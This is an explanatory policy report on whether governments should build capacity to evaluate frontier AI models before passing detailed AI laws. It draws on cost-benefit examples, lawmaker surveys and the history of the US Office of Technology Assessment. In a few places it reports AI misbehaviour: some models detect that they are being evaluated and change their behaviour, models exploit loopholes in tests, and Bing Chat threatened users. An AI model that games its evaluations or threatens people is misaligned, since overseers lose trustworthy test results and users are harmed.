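# Government capacity to evaluate advanced AI models, and whether it should come before detailed AI legislation

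## Background: how models are tested, how laws are made, and what lawmakers do not know

Evaluation capacity is a government's ability to test advanced AI models and interpret the results. It requires staff, money, computing power, secure facilities, access to the models and, where companies will not cooperate, legal powers. Governments began to build this capacity in 2023, as legislatures came under pressure to regulate the same models. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether evaluation capacity or detailed legislation should come first.

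This report is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Current examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Laws define frontier models in different ways, often by the amount of computation used to train them.

### Finding out what a model can do

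Nobody can calculate from a frontier model's design what it will be able to do, the way an engineer can calculate from drawings how much weight a bridge will bear. Developers choose the structure of the network, the training data and a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and, in later rounds, performs tasks well. This training, rather than a programmer, produces the model's abilities, and researchers can so far identify only fragments of them by examining the numbers.

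Researchers can do some forecasting with "scaling laws", regularities that link the size of a training run to the model's average error. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) say in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that these give a high-level indication of what future systems will do. (Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark at the AI company Anthropic.) But researchers can't tell from a lower average error whether the next model will be able to break into a power company's network, so someone has to test it.

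An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into computers. She builds fifty practice machines with no outside connection, gives each one a security flaw and hides a password behind it. The model gets an hour per machine. If it finds 31 passwords, it scores 62%, and she can compare that with the score of a professional who took the same test.

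That is a test of capability. To test behaviour, she would give the model a routine maintenance job on the same machines and watch whether it stays within its permissions and reports honestly what it did. To test safeguards, she would take the finished product, with its trained refusals and filters, pose as a criminal and try to talk it into helping. A model can score 62% on the capability test and still refuse every criminal's request. The score then matters mainly if someone steals the model or finds a way around the refusals.

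### Statutes, delegated rules, standards and promises

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Normally only the legislature can change it, which usually takes years. In the United States, a bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

A delegated rule is a binding rule that an agency makes under a power in a statute. Agencies can usually change a rule faster than legislators can change a statute, though US agencies must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer them, which often takes a year or more. A standard is a technical document, for instance on how to run and record a test, that experts agree on through a standards body. The International Organization for Standardization expects a new standard to take about three years. Companies may ignore a standard unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A voluntary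 agreement needs only the parties' consent. Within weeks, a developer can promise a government pre-deployment access, meaning a chance to test a model before its release, but it can withdraw the promise just as quickly.

Delegated rules appeal to people who worry about both ignorance and speed, because the rules bind companies but an agency can still revise them. That route became harder in the US in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that the decision had moved responsibility for some of the most complex areas of the economy from agency specialists to congressional offices that were already overstretched. Congress can still delegate the details to an agency, but it has to be more explicit about what it is delegating, which takes some knowledge of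 the subject.

### Three gaps in knowledge

Complaints that governments "don't understand AI" run together several kinds of ignorance, and they have different cures.

Many lawmakers lack general technical understanding. They may not know what training is, or what a benchmark score does and does not imply. Teaching and good advisers help with this.

Companies also hold facts that governments do not, such as the results of internal tests or how often a safeguard has failed. Even a senator with a doctorate in machine learning would need companies to disclose these facts or give her access, just as her colleagues would.

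Lawmakers also lack some facts that nobody has yet. No developer can say with confidence what its model after next will be able to do, or how well a model's good behavior in tests predicts good behavior in use.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives two cases that help distinguish secrets from unknowns. COMPAS is a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess them if the owner had to disclose them. Some frontier models, by contrast, detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and even full access to a model's internal numbers and training logs is not enough to determine how it would otherwise act. Working alone, Rost rated six systems of oversight and offers the broader pattern only as a hypothesis, but the contrast between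 these two cases does not depend on the ratings.

Idaho's legislature ran into the same limit in 2019, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff recount in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. A bill on risk-assessment tools like COMPAS originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Some members denied that there was any racial bias to find, and others doubted that anyone could carry out the validation. The sponsors dropped the requirement, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Requiring companies to hand over what they had was much easier than requiring a proof that people did not agree how to give.

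A public testing body can close a good part of the information gap between companies and government, because its staff can measure a model themselves instead of taking the developer's word. How much of the gap it can close depends on its access. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to company information. A government with only that access learns about a model after the public has it. Pre-deployment access closes more of the gap, but testing will not uncover a company's past accidents or its plans for next year, so to learn about those a government needs to require companies to disclose them.

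A testing body can also produce new knowledge by running experiments that nobody has run. In 2019, before frontier models existed, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that many performed markedly worse for some demographic groups, as Whittlestone and Clark describe. The agency had been comparing vendors on accuracy since 2000, and the 2019 report added a broad comparison across demographic groups. However, where science has not produced a valid test, a public institute is no more able to get an answer than anyone else.

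A testing body helps least with lawmakers' own understanding. Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house testers to end up advising other parts of government, which is plausible. But the face recognition study came with about 1,200 pages of technical analysis, and a legislature still needs someone who can understand it.

### What surveys of lawmakers have measured

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a sample of legislators factual questions about AI. Researchers and reporters have instead looked at qualifications, asked about AI use, or asked people how well informed they feel.

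In *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures*, Shields and Eje (2026) used a Rutgers University database of state legislators with a background in science, technology or health care. They concluded that very few have a background in AI or the grounding needed to legislate on it. Their first recommendation was to place AI expertise in legislative staff and other offices, where members can use it.

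Evidence about Congress members' use of AI comes mostly from interviews. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) interviewed more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used AI. They included the chairs of the Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees and the senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce and Appropriations committees. The sample was not random, and the reporters also met frequent users, including a 76-year-old congressman who had gone back to university to study machine learning. Restrictions explain some of the low use, as senators are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026).

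Frank Pallone, a Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, dismissed the concern that lawmakers may not use AI themselves, saying that nobody needs to take heroin to know that it should be regulated. That is a fair argument about whether to regulate. But the details of drug law rest on the work of chemists and toxicologists, so the comparison supports having experts more than it supports doing without them.

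A broader poll shows AI use rising among federal policymakers. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). In Ohio, 40 of the state's 132 legislators answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. Most used AI in their legislative work, yet 38% could not say whether government should use more of it, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). About a fifth of the Democrats and a quarter of the Republicans were undecided on which level of government should regulate AI. Using AI evidently does not guarantee a view on AI policy, and neither poll measured whether respondents knew how the technology works.

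Surveys of how well people feel they understand AI address this question more directly, but they are older or from further afield. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). Of those who answered, 59% said they understood the ethical issues around AI, 47% said they understood the privacy issues, and 92% wanted continuous training. In Britain, only 23% of members of parliament felt in June 2023 that they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). YouGov polled 108 members for that survey, and only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that 54% of local officials surveyed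 in 2022 and 2023 did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

All this supports the claim that few legislators have technical training, but not any particular figure for how many understand AI in 2026.

Legislators who lack expertise can rely on advisers who have it, but Congress has fewer such advisers than it used to. By Noveck's figures, in-house expertise at the three agencies that do research, audits and cost estimates for Congress has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s, and committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. A trainer who visits congressional offices for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit, says in a piece for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that some staff are very comfortable with AI tools and others have never used them. Samuel Hammond, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, hears from staff whose only instruction is that their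 boss wants to do something on AI.

Hammond was speaking to Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which argues that company briefings fill that gap. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying across all subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Lawmakers who cannot judge technical claims therefore get many of them from companies that hold the facts and have a stake in the outcome.

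### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Law changes more slowly than technology, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. The IPU's *Artificial intelligence* describes the problem as worldwide, with AI developing faster than parliamentarians can understand or regulate it. In an April survey of senior US congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% named a federal AI framework as likely to pass before the current Congress ends. By late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections dealt with electricity costs. State legislators have at least proposed more, introducing 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in roughly the first half of 2026, by Transformer's count.

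Legislatures are slow both to pass a first law and to make each later correction, so a mistake in a statute can stay in force through several generations of models.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms have built so much around it that changing course is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought its worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

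Whittlestone and Clark start from Collingridge's argument but do not think early ignorance is inevitable. Technologies that were then surprising governments, such as face recognition and faked video, had been in research for well over a decade, and anyone could have followed their progress in published papers and test scores. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not start measuring this kind of progress, new products would keep surprising them, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Governments would learn less from published papers today because the leading companies no longer disclose much about how they build their models, which strengthens the case for access to the models themselves.

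Measurement helps with only half of the dilemma, however. A government that tests models for five years may learn what its law should contain, but by then hospitals, banks and its own ministries may run on systems the law would have to change. Legislating early avoids this because the systems are still easy to change, but the drafters may focus on the wrong problems.

### Capacity first, law first, both together or neither

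A government that puts capacity first builds the ability to test models before it enacts detailed rules on them, though it may pass a short statute early on to fund the testers or require developers to give them access. A government that puts law first enacts binding duties now and builds the means to enforce them at the same time or later. A single act can do both by creating a testing body and giving it the power to make rules and revise them as results come in. A government can also do neither, and rely on voluntary agreements, the courts and the general law on negligence and consumer protection.

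A survey by Jacobson and colleagues gives some evidence of what legislators prefer, though it dates from the winter before ChatGPT's release and only about 2% of those invited took part. Of the 129 US state legislators who responded, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Support for increasing government's own capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

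## The argument for building capacity before detailed rules, and the objections

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", a version of Collingridge's problem in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy. People who favour building capacity first want governments to use the waiting time to produce the missing evidence themselves.

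### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal to measure and monitor AI

Whittlestone and Clark made their proposal in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts, which was too slow. They wanted regular figures on the AI systems in use and on the research likely to produce the next ones.

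They distinguish measuring, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means doing so repeatedly to detect changes. From a single test of speech recognition, a ministry might learn that a product works poorly with a regional accent. By repeating the test every six months, it could see whether vendors are fixing the fault. To follow research, officials would count papers, track benchmark scores and estimate the computing power used to produce new results. If they saw tools for attacking computer systems improving faster than tools for defending them, they could fund defence early.

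A government can pay for a measure where no good one exists. For instance, robots are hard to compare because every laboratory tests them in different surroundings. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held an annual contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves, which showed how well the robots of the time handled a real warehouse job. Amazon then ended the contest, but a government could keep a similar one going for as long as it needed the results.

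Whittlestone and Clark would have let universities and companies do some of the technical work, but they wanted governments to choose the questions and keep the data and tools. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests. They also warned that a government could set up a measurement body whose results never reach decision-makers. They therefore proposed starting with small pilots, each answering a question a department already had, such as which industries are adopting AI or what harm it has caused nationally.

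Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is a reason to build capacity whatever happens to legislation, but it does not by itself show that detailed rules should wait. They expected measurement to help enforce the AI Act that the EU had just proposed, because companies keep updating their products and someone has to check that they still comply.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating for now while building, as fast as possible, the ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

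The argument for building capacity first rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them. The third is that governments will inevitably oversee any technology that matters so much to national security. The fourth is that building the institutions for this takes years, so a government that waits until transformative systems arrive will start too late.

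The first and last assumptions are in tension. If transformative AI arrives in three years and a competent testing body takes five to build, a government that put capacity first will have neither good tests nor a law. Winter and Bullock's answer is to spend almost without limit, which makes the proposal "radical". They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth its cost if it had a 5% chance of improving so large a transition. But hiring testers takes time even with ample money. By their own account, both Washington and Brussels struggle to hire AI specialists because of slow procedures as well as low pay.

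Their opponents can use the same arithmetic to argue that if a 5% chance of a better outcome justifies almost any public expense, it might also justify giving up a good deal of innovation. Winter and Bullock reply that transformative AI could prevent catastrophes as well as cause them, so slowing it down might cause as much harm as it prevents. They admit that nobody can calculate which effect is larger, and rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Readers who doubt that this holds for transformative AI have little reason to accept their preference for delaying strict rules.

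Most of the measures they propose gather information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters, such as internal test results, to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would later check whether companies follow those policies. Employees could warn a designated agency about a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if their employer had broken no law. US law already gives this protection to people who report hazards on the railways. Government testers would evaluate models, and public money would help independent testing organisations grow. Winter and Bullock suggest better pay for government specialists and a reserve corps of private-sector experts officials could call on in an emergency. They would also let an agency define "frontier model", because a numerical threshold fixed in a statute can go out of date within months.

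They say these measures would impose only "negligible" burdens on AI companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

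However, running the safety tests behind the email costs far more than sending it. The rule looked light because the leading companies already ran such tests, and a new competitor might find it more burdensome. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more of a burden than reports, and that badly designed reporting duties could harm innovation. Their claim therefore applies to well-designed rules, and a government that is only starting to learn about frontier models may not design them well.

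Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that regulators who have this capacity will look for reasons to use it. They reply that collecting reports and running tests are not powers to ban anything, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. This is a good answer for an institute that can only publish its findings, but a weaker one for an agency that also defines "frontier model", because widening the definition brings more companies under every duty attached to it.

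Delegating the definition also takes a political decision away from elected members. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict, because an agency that skips public consultation can act faster but hears from fewer people. They would limit what the legislature delegates and have Congress and the White House oversee how the agency uses its powers. But Congress would need its own technical advisers to supervise the agency, just as it does to write the delegation. Winter and Bullock also argue, plausibly, that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to undemocratic emergency measures, such as taking over AI development.

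White House supervision is also no protection if the White House itself abuses the power. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They also suggest barring officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They think being good at testing is unlikely to make a government more dangerous to its citizens. That seems right for most tests, but an office that measures how well models break into computers also learns which model does it best. A statute that sets up such an office should specify who may see the results.

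### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule against some danger from frontier models. A needless rule would do society 10 units of harm, and a real danger that nobody prevents would do 40. The chance that the rule is needed is 0.3. All these numbers are invented.

- **Legislating now** costs 0.7 × 10 = 7 in expectation, because there is a 0.7 chance that the rule is needless.
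- **Waiting** costs 0.3 × 40 = 12, because there is a 0.3 chance that the harm occurs.
- **Building capacity first** costs 1 for the testers. If the danger is real, it leads to a timely law with probability *q*, so the expected total is 1 + 12(1 − *q*).

Building capacity first beats waiting if *q* is above 1/12. It beats legislating now only if 12(1 − *q*) is less than 6, so *q* must be above 1/2.

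The chance of a timely law, *q*, is the chance that tests reveal the danger in time multiplied by the chance that the legislature then acts. If those chances are 0.8 and 0.6, *q* is 0.48 and building capacity first costs 7.24, slightly more than the 7 for legislating now. If the legislature has only a 0.5 chance of acting on a warning, even perfect tests would only lower the cost of building capacity first to 7, the same as legislating now.

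Neither testing nor legislation looks reliable in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by the US Congress in 2023 became law.

Winter and Bullock favour conditional rules, passed in advance, that take effect when a stated event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test. The legislature then does not have to assemble a majority during a crisis. But legislators must describe the danger before anyone has seen it, and a badly chosen test could miss it.

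The example leaves out false alarms, and this omission makes building capacity first look better than it is. Suppose that when the rule is not needed, there is a 10% chance that misleading tests lead the legislature to pass it. That adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 to the expected loss from building capacity first, so *q* must exceed about 0.56.

It also assumes that a law passed now would work, which favours legislating early. If the early law failed to prevent the harm one time in four because its drafters misunderstood the danger, legislating now would cost 10, and capacity first would win with any *q* above 0.25. Much of the disagreement is about how well an early law would work, because people who think early laws usually fail can accept a slower legislature than people who think a rough law is good enough.

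Finally, a government can legislate now and also build capacity. It then spends 1 on testers, and if they show that the rule is unnecessary, the legislature can repeal it. With these numbers, doing both is better than legislating alone if the chance of such a repeal is greater than one in seven. However, legislatures are also slow to repeal laws.

### Waiting, and relying on existing law

The case for waiting is stronger than the example makes it look. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company with a lease on a copper deposit has the right to dig but no obligation to. If the copper price is uncertain, the lease is worth something even while the company does nothing, because it can dig if the price rises and walk away if it falls. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option,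 so a new rule's benefits must make up for the flexibility they lose by committing to it.

Rinehart also thinks a government could rely on existing rules and powers while it waits. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection powers, product recalls and court rulings on discrimination by algorithms. If the chance that a new rule is needed is only 0.1 in the example, the expected loss is 4 from waiting and 9 from legislating now, so following Rinehart's advice is clearly better than passing the rule.

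But an option is worth holding only if its owner will learn something and can still act on it. A mining company that never checks the copper price gains nothing from its lease. Even with the chance at 0.1, paying 1 for capacity is better than simply waiting if *q* exceeds 0.25. Rinehart himself says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and someone has to do that work. His argument therefore counts against early detailed rules but supports paying for tests.

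Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that new technology needs new statutes. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. In his view, the resulting laws protect established firms, discourage experiments and replace general principles with brittle special rules. He argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good detailed rules require, and that the largest companies have the motive and organisation to shape whatever passes. He would rely on the general law of negligence, contract, property and crime, which applies to everyone and which judges extend case by case.

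This is a strong position for many injuries. A patient harmed by a chatbot's medical advice can sue without waiting for an AI statute. But a court acts only after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to show who was at fault. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms from AI can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. A company could never pay the damages for a harm on the scale of an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should.

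Dickinson's argument is much stronger against special rules for AI than against testing. Judges deciding a negligence case would benefit from independent evidence of what a model could do. But his warning about capture applies to a testing body too, especially one that hires from the companies it tests and depends on their goodwill for access.

### When "more evidence first" becomes delay

Postponing detailed rules can mean they never get written, even if nobody says so. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They place recent remarks about AI regulation beside older ones about tobacco and climate, including a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, and invite readers to guess which is which.

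Casper and colleagues think the available evidence understates the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have received money from technology companies. A good safety record can also mislead, as when nine successful flights of the space shuttle *Challenger* helped engineers discount warnings before the tenth.

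Their remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, as when food companies have to print nutrition facts on the label. Casper and colleagues say that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and a public institute that evaluates AI systems. In their comparison from February 2025, Britain had only the institute.

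They also explain why some evidence may never exist unless the law requires it. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent may later read an engineer's email to a jury. A testing institute that examines the finished model can't recover a warning nobody wrote down.

This objection is serious for a government that builds an institute and does nothing more. It applies much less to Winter and Bullock's proposal, because its reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections are themselves process regulation. Some people fear that such duties will lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

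One of the papers they criticized was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to undo. Casper and colleagues called its milestones too vague to act on and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to industry. Bommasani later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited. It also accepts a broader range of evidence than medicine does, since the science of AI evaluation is too immature to have an equivalent of the clinical trial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers. So the two camps now largely agree that law should help produce evidence.

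Supporters of building capacity first have not settled how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Winter and Bullock want governments to act if it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but do not say what would count as clear. This leaves the approach open to the charge of indefinite delay, because a company facing a costly rule can always ask for one more study. A legislature can guard against this by naming, in the statute that creates the testing body, the results that would trigger a rule and a date by which it must vote even if the tests are inconclusive.

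OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger testing role for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Winter and Bullock welcome such support, but a sceptic will suspect that companies prefer being tested to being regulated. Some surely do, though that doesn't make testing a bad idea, and Rinehart observes that companies often want clear rules as well, because legal uncertainty is expensive. Which version of the policy a company supports is more telling. Voluntary testing suits companies because they can withdraw access whenever they like. Compulsory incident reports and outside audits are less comfortable for them, but Winter and Bullock say that some leading developers have asked for auditing requirements.

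### Binding duties now

A legislature that does not want to wait can impose duties without writing detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because someone has to judge each case.

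Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and move towards rules as good practice emerges. Regulators would watch companies closely and urgently build their own expertise. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. A few duties could be specific from the start, such as reporting specified facts.

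Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions, and the most important here is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That is often true of expert work, since an examiner with enough expertise can find a flaw in an argument she could not have written herself. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to have some of the necessary expertise soon and to borrow the rest from outside. If regulators can't get that expertise, the company will in effect decide for itself what "safe" means. Starting with principles puts a binding law in place sooner, but the law will not do much until the regulator has capable staff.

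*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes starting with a register. Hadfield argues that a government cannot regulate things it doesn't know about, which is why states have registered land, companies, cars and pesticides. The US has no such register for frontier models. In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers file confidential details of their most advanced models: the computing power and data used in training, the number of parameters, the tests run, and the known capabilities and risks. Models would not have to meet any standard. The three proposed an initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, without claiming that models became dangerous at that point.

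The register's staff would learn from the filings, and the register could become a regulator if the evidence showed a need for one. In this plan, a short, early law creates the capacity. That addresses a weakness of voluntary testing, where an institute can test only the models of companies that choose to cooperate.

Hadfield's register would also let the government quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, because business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a job applicant is allowed to work. Winter and Bullock's reassurance that gathering information is not a power to ban does not apply to this power to suspend. A legislature that wanted it would have to settle who may use it, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

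The strictest position is to restrict frontier AI until its developers can show that it is safe, either by banning some research or by requiring licenses like those for new medicines. The best argument for this starts with the size of the possible harm. If the harm in the example cost 400 instead of 40 and nothing else changed, legislating now would still cost 7, waiting would cost 120, and capacity first would need a *q* above 0.95, which no government could promise. Some disasters are also permanent, unlike a needless rule, which a legislature can repeal.

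Winter and Bullock accept that a small chance of catastrophe can justify precaution in theory. But they doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states carried on, and they think the lost benefits could be enormous. The first doubt changes the numbers considerably. If the early law had only an even chance of preventing the harm, the expected loss from legislating now would be 67, and building capacity first would need a *q* of only 0.45. They also urge people who want stricter laws to support the modest measures anyway, arguing that a treaty against frontier AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

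A licensing system would need evaluation capacity more than any other arrangement would, because officials would have to decide whether each developer had proved its case. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A licensing office today would therefore have to refuse every applicant or accept weaker proof than its statute seemed to demand. A legislature can pass a ban without hiring any testers, but a licensing system would need competent examiners by the time the first application arrived.

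## The US Office of Technology Assessment: technical advice inside a legislature

A legislature that lets an agency test models and write rules still needs its own advisers to check the agency's work. From 1974 to 1995, the US Congress had an office of such advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

In the 1960s Congress was voting on ever larger science programmes and got its information about them mainly from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the very scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

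In October 1972, Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which required OTA to give early warning of the likely good and bad effects of new technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. Executive agencies had to hand over information that OTA requested, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents. OTA could not itself operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", but it could pay others for technical work.

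OTA's budget grew from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 during the agency's last decade, and OTA hired many contractors for specialist knowledge. It produced about 750 publications, counting background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### How OTA produced a report

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, though the board or the director could also start one. OTA's staff and contractors defined the question and assembled a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. They then gathered evidence and wrote a draft for outside review. The final report set out several policies Congress could adopt, with the case for and against each, and recommended none. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, thought this suited Congress better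 than the consensus advice of the National Academies, because many members want to know their options without being told what to do.

OTA took most of a decade to earn trust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 its founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Board members had their own aides working inside the office. The second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence from the committees and published his own list of priorities, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, kept OTA out of party fights, and the board stopped getting involved in hiring and the choice of panels.

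### A report on lie detectors and the law that followed

In March 1983 President Reagan issued a directive that would have let agencies investigating leaks require employees to take polygraph (lie detector) tests. The Pentagon also wanted to use the tests more widely. The House Government Operations Committee asked OTA whether polygraphs worked.

OTA had no laboratory, so it reviewed existing studies. It published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* that November, eight months after the directive. In ten studies of real criminal cases, examiners had wrongly judged an average of 19% of innocent people to be lying, with rates ranging from 0 to 75%. OTA found some evidence that polygraphs helped in investigating a specific crime, but very little research to support using them to screen large groups of people.

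Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. It stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants, but let them request a test when investigating a specific theft or similar loss. OTA had drawn a similar distinction, and supporters of the law cited the agency's study.

OTA gave Congress a careful summary of the science, but it can't take credit for the law itself, because unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against the tests and a number of states had already restricted them. The act also exempts government employers, although the committee's original question was about government employees. Polygraphs are no more accurate when a government uses them, so Congress must have had reasons other than accuracy for deciding whom to protect.

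### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress's own staff. The House did not appoint its half of OTA's board. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving what was left into the Congressional Research Service. The House voted for a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service. In the end, Congress funded only OTA's closure.

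The saving was trivial beside the federal budget, so critics needed a better argument than cost. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that Congress's auditors, its research service and the National Academies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the auditors were not scientists and that the research service was busy answering members' questions. Later events mostly supported Inouye. The auditors' office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA produced 750 publications, and although many were short, which makes the two counts not directly comparable, the gap is very large.

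OTA was also slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many came out well after Congress had decided. Defenders point out that OTA staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote shorter papers while a study was under way, which partly answers the criticism. Much of the delay came from the panels and outside reviews that made people trust the reports, so OTA could not have become much faster without losing some of that trust.

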